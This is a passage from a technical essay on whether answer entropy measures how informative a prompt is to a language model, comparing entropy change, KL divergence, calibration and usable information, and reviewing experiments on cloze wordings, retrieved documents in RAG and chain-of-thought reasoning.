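In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that a person shouldn't throw away an observation because it leaves them more uncertain than before. Such an observation is "just as informative" as one that sharpens their beliefs, because it shows that they had probably concentrated on a wrong value. DeGroot therefore uses the new beliefs to compare the best available decision with the one the person would have made without the observation. The difference is never negative, since the old decision is still available.

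The size of the gain depends on what the person has to decide. If they must state a probability for every answer, and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave the true one, DeGroot's formula yields the KL divergence. If they must name one answer and only a correct one counts, it yields the new probability of the new favourite minus the new probability of the old favourite. In this second case, the story with cowboys is worth nothing, because France is still as good a guess as Texas, while the complete reversal is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Likewise, someone who will use only the model's top answer gains nothing from rewording a prompt if that answer stays on top, whatever happens to the entropy.

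Psychologists argued over the same choice in the 1990s. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) studied a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, but in the classic results only 4% of people chose that pair, and 46% chose the A and the 2.

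Oaksford and Chater proposed that people are trying to find out whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated, and that they choose the cards they expect to reduce the entropy over these two hypotheses the most. If the hypotheses are equally likely, a tenth of cards have a vowel, and a fifth of the consonants have an even number behind them, their formula gives an expected reduction of 0.61 bits for the A, 0.07 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and 0 for the K. So when vowels and even numbers are rare, the popular 2 is a slightly better choice than the logically correct 7.

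Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality in the Selection Task*, objected that this measure is "normatively inadequate" as an account of what knowledge is worth to a person. Oaksford and Chater defined the information from one turned card as the reduction in uncertainty, so a card that reversed someone's belief by taking the rule's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 would give zero information. Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, replied that an equivalent measure satisfies the normative concern. KL divergence is equivalent in that its expected value for every card is the same as the expected fall in entropy, so the model's predictions don't change. It also can't be negative for any single card. But the equivalence helps only someone who is choosing which card to turn. A researcher who has already run a prompt and wants to know what it did to the model's answer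 is like someone looking at a turned card, and has to choose between the measures.

Neuroscientists have given the most exact account of this trade-off. In *How to Measure the Information Gained from One Symbol* (1999), DeWeese and Meister looked for a way to divide mutual information among individual stimuli or responses. According to Bezzi's *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, they proved that the entropy difference is the only additive way to divide it and that KL divergence is the only way that is never negative. Any weighted mixture of the two also averages to the mutual information, but has neither property in full.

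A measure is additive if the contributions of successive observations sum to the total. Suppose one observation moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, and a second moves them back. The changes in entropy are +0.53 and −0.53 bits, which sum to zero, as they should when the probabilities end where they began. The KL divergences are 0.74 and 0.53 bits, which sum to 1.27, although the divergence between the first and last distributions is 0. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) accepts negative values because the measure would not be additive without them.

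*Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) instead treats KL divergence as the information gained and Lindley's quantity as only a difference in uncertainty. To make the gains from successive observations add up, it recomputes the value of earlier observations whenever new evidence arrives, weighting each answer by its latest probability. In the example, the first observation is then worth −0.53 bits, because it moved beliefs away from where they ended up, and the second is worth +0.53. The gains now add up, but they can be negative again. Neither problem arises for expected information. DeGroot proved that it adds up for every measure of the kind he considered, which corrected a claim, which he traces to Lindley, that only the logarithmic measure has this property.

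Bezzi gives an example in which the two measures produce opposite rankings. A place cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is in one particular spot. Bezzi imagines a rat running along a track with six positions. The cell fires at a variable rate of around 20 times a second at one position and is silent at the other five. Because a variable rate is less predictable than silence, the cell's own spot is the least informative position by entropy difference. It is the most informative by KL divergence, which fits the ordinary view that the cell marks that spot. In a simplified version with 16 equally likely firing rates at the cell's spot, the entropy difference is −2.7 bits there and 1.3 bits at each of the other positions, while the KL divergences are 2.6 and 0.26 bits. Neuroscientists are still proposing other ways to divide the total information, for example in *Decomposing stimulus-specific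 sensory neural information via diffusion models* (2025).

A language model template has the same structure, with the input as the stimulus and the answer as the response. The marginal entropy minus the answer entropy for one prompt is DeWeese and Meister's entropy difference. Suppose a model is asked for people's native languages. It confidently answers "French" for most of them, but for one person it splits its probability between Tamil and Telugu. The "French" prompts score better on entropy, although the split answer is the clearest case of the model using the person's name. KL divergence from the average answer distribution would be highest for that case.

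### The model's uncertainty and the world's

The literature on experiments assumes that the new beliefs are right, because they follow from the evidence by the rules of probability. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) warns in its abstract that all its criteria assume the true explanation is among the hypotheses, and that this may be their main weakness. Assuming that the new beliefs are right is even less safe with language models. A false hint that moves a model from France to Texas produces the same 2.54 bits of KL divergence as a true one, because neither KL divergence nor the fall in entropy takes the correct answer into account.

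To bring it in, let P be the true distribution, with P(y) the frequency with which y is the right answer given everything in the prompt, and let Q be the model's answer distribution. The log loss is −log₂ Q(y) for the answer y that turns out to be right, so it is the model's surprise at the truth. Its expected value is the cross-entropy CE(P, Q), and KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus H(P), so

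expected log loss = CE(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term is the world's uncertainty, which no model can remove without a more specific question. The second is the extra loss from the model's mistakes about the probabilities. The answer entropy, H(Q), appears in neither term. In the next table, the model always gives France a probability of 0.9 and Texas 0.1, and only the truth varies.

| True probabilities (France, Texas) | H(P) | KL(P‖Q) | Expected log loss | Answer entropy H(Q) |
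|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

The loss varies by a factor of more than twenty while the answer entropy stays the same. The two are equal in the second row, where the model's probabilities match the true ones, but equality on average needs less than that. It needs full calibration: among all prompts for which the model gives the distribution q, each answer y must be right with frequency q(y). For such a group of prompts,

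average log loss = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y) = H(q)

and averaging over all the groups gives

expected log loss = average entropy

Low entropy implies good answers when the model is fully calibrated. If a model is fully calibrated under two prompt templates, the template with the lower average entropy also has the lower expected log loss, so no answer key is needed to compare them. Entropy also sets a lower bound on accuracy. A calibrated model's accuracy equals its average top probability, which is at least 2^(−H), where H is the average entropy in bits. A fully calibrated model with an average entropy of 1 bit is therefore right at least half the time, and one with 0.47 bits at least 72% of the time.

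A calibrated model can still lack information that would settle the answer. Suppose that every question has one correct answer, which is France for 90% of the questions and Texas for the rest, and that the model can't distinguish the two kinds. If it assigns 0.9 to France and 0.1 to Texas every time, it is fully calibrated. Its log loss is 0.15 bits on the France questions and 3.32 bits on the Texas questions, which averages to 0.47 bits, the same as its answer entropy. All of this loss comes from the missing information, because each question has only one answer. Answer entropy can't distinguish this case from one in which the question itself has two possible answers.

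Calibration of the top answer alone, which researchers often check, does not guarantee that entropy equals expected log loss. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three answers, and they are right 70%, 0% and 30% of the time. The model's confidence in its first answer is calibrated, but its entropy is 1.16 bits and its expected log loss is 1.36 bits.

The condition must also hold under both prompts in a comparison. Suppose that the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 for France, Texas, Europe and Kentucky are fully calibrated, and that a new wording sharpens them as halving the softmax temperature would. The entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.19 bits, but the expected log loss rises from 1.75 to 1.96 bits because the true frequencies have not changed. The new wording has only made the model overconfident, although the lower entropy makes it look more informative. How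 closely real models meet the condition has to be measured.

### How rewording can help without adding information

The idea that a better wording gives a model information raises a further puzzle. A well-informed reader learns hardly anything from "The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]" that they wouldn't get from "Paris is the capital of [MASK]". Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" adds even less, yet it sharply raised BERT's accuracy in experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Shannon's theory rules out a gain in information here. Its data processing inequality states that no function of an input can carry more information about the answer than the input itself, and rewording by a fixed rule is a function of the input.

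Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace the problem to the reader that Shannon's theory assumes, who has unlimited computing power. Their example is an intercepted message in a cipher. In Shannon's sense it reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. To a real reader it is almost worthless. Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that a limited reader is able to use. With f[x](y) for the probability that predictor f gives to answer y on input x, they define

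H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same without an input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information. Each entropy is the expected log loss of the best predictor in the family V, measured against the correct answers. Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. A smaller family can raise the two entropies but not lower them.

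Processing can create usable information. Suppose the input is the result of two fair coin tosses, and the question is whether they match. An ideal reader gets 1 bit from the input, which is the whole answer. If V contains only predictors that look at the first item in the input, the usable information is 0, because the first toss alone leaves the odds even. Rewriting the input to begin with "same" or "different" raises the usable information to 1 bit, although this adds nothing that was not in the tosses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same effect for predictors that can only use linear relations. For them, if a network encodes the answer in a strongly nonlinear form, the total information may be high and the usable part low.

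Usable information also depends on direction, unlike Shannon's mutual information, which is the same both ways. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. For a reader limited to fast computation, the input x provides much usable information about such a function's output, but the output provides very little about x. Similarly, a language model may complete "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" more easily than "The capital of France is [MASK]", or the reverse, even though both sentences express the same fact.

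This explains how wording can help a model. BERT is a limited reader, and "the city Paris" may put something it has already learned into a form it can use. A prompt that mentions cowboys, however, changes the right probabilities for every reader, including an ideal one. Experiments on supplementary information can involve both effects, and a change in entropy does not distinguish between them.

However, usable information is a weaker defence of answer entropy than it may seem, because calculating it requires correct answers. Xu and colleagues estimate it from examples with known answers, and prove that the error shrinks as the number of examples grows if the family of predictors is not too complex. They also use the best predictor in the family, which usually has to be trained. A ready-made model with a fixed template is a single predictor, so its log loss is only an upper bound on H_V(Y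 | X) for any family that includes it. Its answer entropy is not guaranteed to be an upper bound unless the model is calibrated.

For a single question, researchers compare the log probability of the correct answer with and without the input. If one predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 without the input, and another from the same family gives it 0.1 with the input, the difference is log₂(0.1/0.3), or −1.58 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses this measure, treats a negative value as a sign that the model would do better to ignore the input. This differs from the negative value in the story about cowboys, where mixed evidence raised the reader's entropy and the new probabilities were the right ones to have. Here the input has moved the prediction away from the correct answer, which can happen even while the entropy falls.

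## What happens to entropy when information is added to a prompt

Researchers have tested how added information affects entropy mainly by working a short, true detail into a cloze prompt or by placing a whole document before a question. Entropy often falls when the addition helps the model, but it also falls in many cases where the addition is irrelevant or the model answers incorrectly. Some true details raise entropy.

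### Seven wordings for every fact

Most paraphrases change both a prompt's content and its sentence structure. Linzbach and colleagues built the CONPARE-LAMA probe to vary one while holding the other fixed. It covers 60 relations from LAMA, 41 of them from Wikidata, and about 57,000 facts whose answers are single tokens for every model in the study. For each relation, the researchers wrote one short template, such as "[S] has occupation [MASK]", and derived six longer ones from it. The longer templates add the type of the subject, the type of the answer, or both, using either an extra clause or an appositive (a noun placed beside another noun to describe the same thing).

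| Added detail | Clausal wording | Appositive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the subject | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK] | The city Paris is the capital of [MASK] |
| Type of the answer | Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country | Paris is the capital of the country [MASK] |
| Both | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK], which is a country | The city Paris is the capital of the country [MASK] |

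The types come from Wikidata, which lists the types that the subject and answer of each relation can have. For capitals, the subject types include "geographic region" and "fictional planet", and the answer types include "capital city" and "fictional city". On average, a relation has 11.6 possible subject types and 7.7 possible answer types, and inserting all of them produces about 34 million prompts.

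The experiment has two rules for choosing one type per fact. Quality Completion uses the type that gives the right word its highest probability. Confidence Completion uses the type that gives any word the highest probability, whether or not that word is right. Someone who doesn't already know the answer could use only Confidence Completion.

Linzbach and colleagues tested the smaller ("base") versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Luke, which extends RoBERTa with a mechanism for named entities. The next table gives P@1 on the 29,523 Wikidata facts, with details chosen by Quality Completion.

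| Prompt | BERT | RoBERTa | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added detail | 27.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Type of the subject, clause | 33.6% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Type of the subject, appositive | 32.1% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Type of the answer, clause | 36.5% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Type of the answer, appositive | 26.3% | 25.7% | 23.4% |

Clauses helped all three models, and giving the answer's type helped more than giving the subject's type. Appositives helped less, and BERT did worse with an appositive that gave the answer's type than with no type information. On the 16 relations from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts, these appositives cut every model's accuracy from about 2.3% to less than 1%.

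The gains are larger than a user could expect, because Quality Completion relies on knowing the correct word. Each fact gets about ten attempts, and only the one most favourable to that word is scored. This makes BERT's decline more striking, because it did worse even with the most favourable types.

Appositives also made the models miss facts that they had answered correctly without added detail. BERT still got 79% of these facts right under all three clausal prompts, but only 51% under all three appositive prompts. The figures were 80% and 54% for RoBERTa, and 78% and 51% for Luke.

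### Clauses lowered entropy and appositives raised it

The entropy experiment covers only the Wikidata facts in a model's top ten for the simple prompt. Linzbach and colleagues expected added details to lower the model's uncertainty about these facts. With clauses chosen by Quality Completion, average entropy fell as they added details and stayed low when a prompt contained both types. With appositives, it rose as they added details, whether they chose them by Quality Completion or Confidence Completion. They show the entropies only in a plot, so the exact size of the changes is unclear, and they don't discuss clauses chosen by Confidence Completion in the text.

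The researchers conclude that clauses let a model use supplementary information, while appositives often act as noise. They suggest three possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't test. Appositives may be rarer in the training text. They also tend to mention something in passing, while a clause asserts it. Finally, an appositive before the blank moves the blank farther from the words that express the relation.

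It is also hard to tell how much the added information itself lowered entropy, because both ways of choosing details favour low entropy. Suppose that with the simple prompt, the model gives France a probability of 0.7 and Texas 0.3, for an entropy of 0.88 bits. Three useless details, each added separately, change France's probability to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which still average 0.7. Quality Completion and Confidence Completion both pick the third detail, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. A researcher who saw only the chosen prompt would conclude that the detail had made the model surer.

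For Confidence Completion, the link to entropy can be made exact. If the top answer among k candidates has probability p, the entropy is at most

h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) is again the entropy of a two-way choice. This ceiling falls as p rises. With LAMA's 21,000 candidates, it is 10.9 bits for a top probability of 0.3 and 6.7 bits for 0.6. Quality Completion has a weaker pull, because raising the right word can also bring it level with a wrong favourite, which raises entropy. But where the right word is already the favourite, as it often is on facts the model knows, choosing the detail that raises it most will usually lower entropy.

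Entropy rose with appositives despite this pull, so the rise is harder to explain away than the fall with clauses. But the way facts were selected works in the opposite direction. A fact enters the sample because the simple prompt did well on it, and sometimes the simple prompt happened to suit that fact. Any rewording is then likely to look worse, even if it is equally good on average.

Both problems affect clauses and appositives alike, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the simple prompt. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers choose the best detail separately for each prompt, so the clause and the appositive for one fact may contain different types of detail. A better test would fix the detail in advance, for instance by using "city" for every capital, and select the known facts with some other prompt.

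### Higher entropy with higher accuracy

Adding appositives that give the subject's type raised BERT's P@1 from 27.9% to 32.1%, even though entropy also rose with appositives. The accuracy figure includes every Wikidata fact, while the entropy figure includes only facts whose correct answer was in the model's top ten. The extra correct answers may have come largely from facts excluded from the entropy figure.

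Adding detail can also correct the answer to a single question while raising its entropy. Suppose the simple prompt gives Texas a probability of 0.8 and France 0.2, and the detail changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The most likely answer is now right, but the entropy has risen from 0.72 to 0.99 bits. The detail is good evidence against the answer that was originally most likely, as the cowboys were in the story about Paris. Anyone who chose prompts by low entropy would reject the detailed prompt.

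However, entropy and accuracy seem to agree on the facts that a model answered correctly with the simple prompt. All of these facts are also in the entropy sample, and the models got far more of them wrong with appositives than with clauses. So the higher entropy with appositives probably reflects a real loss of accuracy on these facts. This is better evidence for the measure than the perplexity study that Linzbach and colleagues cite.

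### Documents in the prompt

Models that write free text can take a whole document in the prompt, which may state the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents related to a question and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) studied how these documents change a model's uncertainty. It tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama2-chat and Mistral, on about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. PopQA has questions about facts from Wikidata, many of them obscure, NQ-open has real Google searches, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

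The researchers estimated predictive entropy as the average surprise, in nats, of ten answers sampled from the model. They compared prompts with no document, a random document from the collection, or the right document for the question.

| Model and dataset | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
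| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

The right document lowered entropy in every row. The irrelevant document did so in four rows, although the change for Llama2-chat on NQ-open was not statistically significant. For Mistral on NQ-open, a random document lowered entropy slightly more than the right one did. But irrelevant documents raised the predictive entropy of both models on TriviaQA, so Soudani and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that any context lowers uncertainty, whether or not it is relevant.

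The prompts with and without documents also contain different instructions. Without a document, the instruction is only to answer the question. With one, it is to answer in at most ten tokens, based on the document or on the model's memory. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so part of the drop from 1.29 to 1.11 may come from the instruction. The instruction is the same for both documents, so it can't explain the difference between 1.11 and 0.34.

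An irrelevant document may also lower entropy by making the model give the same unhelpful reply every time. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any context, the same model got 83.7% of the questions right, including one about which team Kaepernick played for. If a model always replies "Not enough information", its answer entropy is close to zero, but that doesn't show whether it knows the answer.

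Soudani and colleagues used a less strict instruction that allows the model to use its memory, but Mistral's answers became almost as uniform. Another of their measures, which roughly counts the different meanings among the ten sampled answers, fell on PopQA from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with either an irrelevant document or the right one. They don't report what the uniform answers were.

### Five axioms for uncertainty

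Whether a document added to a prompt should lower uncertainty depends on how it affects the answer. Soudani and colleagues set out five axioms for this relationship, assuming the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Their main example is a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

1. The model answers "Old Trafford" with and without the document, and the document supports this. Uncertainty should fall.
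2. The model answers "Wembley" both times, and the document contradicts this. Uncertainty should rise.
3. The model switches from "Wembley" to "Old Trafford", and the document supports the new answer. Uncertainty should fall.
4. The model switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", against the document. Uncertainty should rise.
5. The document is unrelated to the question, and the answer stays the same. Uncertainty should stay about the same.

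The researchers derive the third and fourth axioms from the premise that a wrong answer should always have a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The other three rest on intuition. All five describe how a good error detector should behave, but the definition of entropy doesn't guarantee this behavior. For example, a model can misread the document and become sure of "Wembley", in which case its entropy will be low.

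To test the axioms, the researchers mostly checked the model's answers against the answer key and assumed that the document contradicted any wrong answer. This approach works best with the right document. The next table shows Llama2-chat's average predictive entropy before and after adding that document or, in the last row, an irrelevant one.

| Case | Expected change | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
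| Right answer stays | Fall | 1.24 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| Wrong answer stays | Rise | 1.08 → 0.60 | 1.50 → 1.53 |
| Wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 1.34 → 0.27 | 1.40 → 0.65 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 1.25 → 0.46 | 1.03 → 1.40 |
| Irrelevant document, same answer | None | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 1.16 |

On PopQA, entropy fell by more than 40% even when the model kept a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. Neither fall was statistically significant, perhaps because few questions were in these groups. But with documents from two ordinary search systems, predictive entropy also fell in both groups, and most of the other uncertainty measures fell significantly.

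The results are more favourable on TriviaQA, where entropy rose significantly when a right answer became wrong and fell by half when a wrong answer became right. Soudani and colleagues write that existing methods completely fail the second and fourth axioms, but their own TriviaQA results include this exception.

The scoring may also exaggerate some of the failures. An answer counts as right only if it matches the key token by token, so a change from "Old Trafford" to "Old Trafford stadium" would count as a right answer becoming wrong. A fall in entropy would be reasonable in such a case.

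The last row helps explain the effect of irrelevant documents. Entropy fell from 1.29 to 1.11 over all PopQA questions, but it rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91, when the answer stayed the same. The whole fall must therefore come from questions where the random document changed the model's answer. On these questions, the model moved on average from an uncertain answer to a different, more certain one, even though the document was unrelated to the subject.

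Entropy after a document is added still helps somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the right document on PopQA, average entropy was 0.34 for correct answers that had stayed the same and 0.60 for wrong ones. So it makes more sense to compare the entropy of two answers given under the same conditions than to compare entropy for one question with and without a document.

### Correcting the uncertainty score

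Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor:

corrected score = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × original score

E measures how much the answers with and without the document agree. R₁ is the document's support for the old answer, and R₂ is its support for the new one. All three range from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate support in three ways, one of which uses KL divergence to find the words in the answer whose probabilities the document changed most. MiniCheck, a separate model trained to check claims against a text, gave the best results. The researchers set the four constants using 300 questions with known answers from each dataset, and for MiniCheck they got 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

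With these constants, the document's support for the new answer affects the factor far more than anything else does. If the document fully supports an answer that hasn't changed, the factor is 0.2. If it supports neither the old answer nor a completely different new one, the factor is 1.2. That is too small to reverse the falls in entropy on PopQA, where entropy fell from 1.25 to 0.46 when a right answer became wrong. The correction would raise it only to about 0.56.

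The correction makes the scores better at detecting errors. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers also applied the correction to semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy. For Llama2-chat with documents from the search system Contriever, the AUROC changed as follows.

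| Score | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Predictive entropy, corrected | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Soudani and colleagues credit the axioms for the improvement because the AUROC tended to rise along with the share of questions that satisfied them. But for semantic entropy on NQ-open, the share satisfying the second axiom fell from 34% to 33%, while the AUROC rose by eight points. A simpler explanation is that MiniCheck tests whether the document supports the answer, which adds evidence about correctness that the model's answer distribution doesn't contain.

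Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that judging the documents works better than measuring entropy alone. They gave Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Mistral five retrieved passages per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.79 across six datasets. On a set of questions about things that don't exist, it scored 0.58 to 0.61, little better than guessing. They then trained a small BERT-based model to predict how useful each passage would be to the model answering the question. The score of the most useful passage gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 on that same set of questions.

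The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained it on labelled questions from each task, while entropy needs no labels. They also count every refusal as wrong if the answer key contains something else. A model that consistently replies that the passages lack the information therefore has low entropy and is scored as confidently wrong.

### When irrelevant documents lower certainty

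The benchmark *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding irrelevant documents made a model less certain on two of three tasks. This seems to contradict the other results on irrelevant documents, but *URAG* measured certainty differently and started from a different baseline.

They turned each task into multiple-choice questions and used conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here at least 90%. The researchers ran the model on calibration questions with known answers and scored each right answer as one minus its probability. They then set a cutoff that about 90% of these scores did not exceed. For each new question, they kept every option whose score was no higher than the cutoff. They also used a second version, which scores an option by adding its probability to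 those of all the options ranked above it, and averaged the set sizes from the two. A larger average set means more uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer this method because entropy depends on the softmax temperature and does not measure accuracy. Entropy and set size can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 to the three options of every question, and each option is right that often. The first two options cover 95% of cases, so the sets contain two options, and the entropy is 1.19 bits. Suppose an irrelevant document then changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, while the options are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The model is now overconfident. Its entropy falls to 0.88 bits, but two options cover only 80% of cases, so calibration increases the set size to three.

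The baseline also matters. Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant document with no document, while the benchmark's main test adds ten irrelevant documents to ten from a search system. The next table gives accuracy and average set size for Llama-3.1-8B with the simplest RAG method. In DialFact, the model checks claims made in conversations. In LCA, it chooses a description for a change to a program, and in ODEX, it completes short pieces of code.

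| Documents in the prompt | DialFact | LCA | ODEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 2.55 | 21%, 4.64 | 88%, 1.66 |
| Ten retrieved | 72%, 2.05 | 76%, 2.46 | 86%, 1.69 |
| Ten retrieved and ten irrelevant | 47%, 2.36 | 22%, 4.47 | 85%, 1.64 |

Adding irrelevant documents to useful ones raised the average set size on DialFact from 2.05 to 2.36 and nearly doubled it on LCA. It also erased almost all the accuracy gained from the useful documents. Very little changed on ODEX, where the model did well without help.

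Comparing the last row with the first, however, gives a result closer to that of Soudani and colleagues. On DialFact, the model was exactly as accurate with twenty documents as with none, but its sets were smaller, at 2.36 against 2.55. Some of this difference may come from coverage, since the smaller sets contained the right answer 90% of the time and the larger ones 93%. On LCA, the sets were also slightly smaller, with nearly the same accuracy and about equal coverage.

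The benchmark also includes versions of DialFact and ODEX in which every available document concerns healthcare. This is closer to the test with a single random document. On the DialFact version, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell slightly, from 27% to 24%, while its set size fell from 2.73 to 2.62. In a variant where the prompt also showed the model its own earlier confidence scores, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 43% to 34%, and its set size grew from 2.55 to 2.69. Irrelevant documents therefore don't consistently increase or decrease set size, even within the same benchmark.

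Across methods, accuracy and set size had a correlation of −0.76, partly by construction, because a system that is often wrong needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage. The coverage guarantee also requires that the calibration questions resemble the new ones. Conformal sets can also make a misled model look more certain. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues again showed the model its earlier confidence scores, but swapped the highest with a lower one. Without documents, the average set on DialFact shrank from 2.55 to 2.02 options, but the sets contained the right answer only 73% of the time, below the promised 90%.

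### Tests with newer models

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tests the first axiom on more recent models, using questions that a model answers correctly both with and without relevant documents, so the documents only confirm the answer. It measures confidence by the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which is closely related to entropy. The tests covered Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B on four datasets. The documents made the model significantly more confident in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning. On NQ, none of the models became significantly more confident, and the results for two of them were in the opposite direction. So a document that supports a correct answer doesn't reliably make a model more confident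 in it.

Newer models still have trouble with context that contradicts what they learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) compares passages that agree with a model's knowledge with passages that contradict it. On tasks where the model should answer from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. On tasks where the model should rely on its own knowledge, implausible contradictions did less harm than plausible ones because the model was more likely to ignore them. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a user could have detected the errors from the model's entropy.

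An experiment with images suggests why evidence can raise or lower entropy. *SPOT-E* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. It identifies the part of a picture to which the model's answer entropy is most sensitive, then blurs that part more and more. Entropy was typically low when the evidence was clear and highest when it was ambiguous. It could fall again once the blur had effectively erased the evidence, because the model relied on its prior expectations or on something else in the picture. If documents have a similar effect, a partly relevant one may leave a model less certain than a useless one.

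KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, since it is as high for a false hint as for a true one. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026), a paper on choosing which text to keep in a model's prompt, gives the example of two passages about where the 2021 Super Bowl was played. One correctly names Tampa, Florida, and the other names Glendale, Arizona. Filtering passages by how much they change the answer distribution would keep both.

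When models reason step by step before answering, they also add text to their own prompts, since each step becomes part of the context for the next. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) compares prompts that ask for such reasoning with standard prompts, on tasks with a fixed list of answers such as "yes" and "no". The reasoning prompts produced much lower entropy, and correct answers had lower entropy than incorrect ones. The researchers read this as a sign that reasoning narrows the model's predictions to more relevant words.

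That reading needs an extra assumption, because a wrong step can also narrow the predictions. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the fall in answer entropy after a reasoning step separately from the gain in probability of the valid answers, and states as a proposition that the first does not imply the second. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.4 to France, which is the right answer, 0.4 to Texas and 0.2 to Kentucky. If a mistaken step about cowboys changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the entropy falls from 1.52 to 0.92 bits, even though France has become less likely.

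## Choosing prompts without labelled answers

A model can be as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one, so low entropy on a single question is weak evidence of a prompt's quality. Methods for choosing prompts without an answer key therefore compare the model's answers to many inputs. Suppose a task has two possible answers, A and B, and a researcher tries three templates on two inputs, one of which should get A and the other B. With the constant template, the model answers A both times, with certainty. With the evenly split template, the model gives A and B a probability of 50% each on both inputs. With the responsive template, the model gives the two inputs different answers, each with certainty.

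| Template | Probability of A for each input | Average entropy | Marginal entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Responsive | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As with the prompts about Paris and Rome, average entropy alone can't separate the constant template from the responsive one, and marginal entropy can't separate the responsive template from the evenly split one. Mutual information separates both pairs. But it can't separate the responsive template from one that swaps the answers, giving B to the input that should get A and A to the other, because that template also has a mutual information of 1 bit even though all its answers are wrong.

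### Five scores for a prompt

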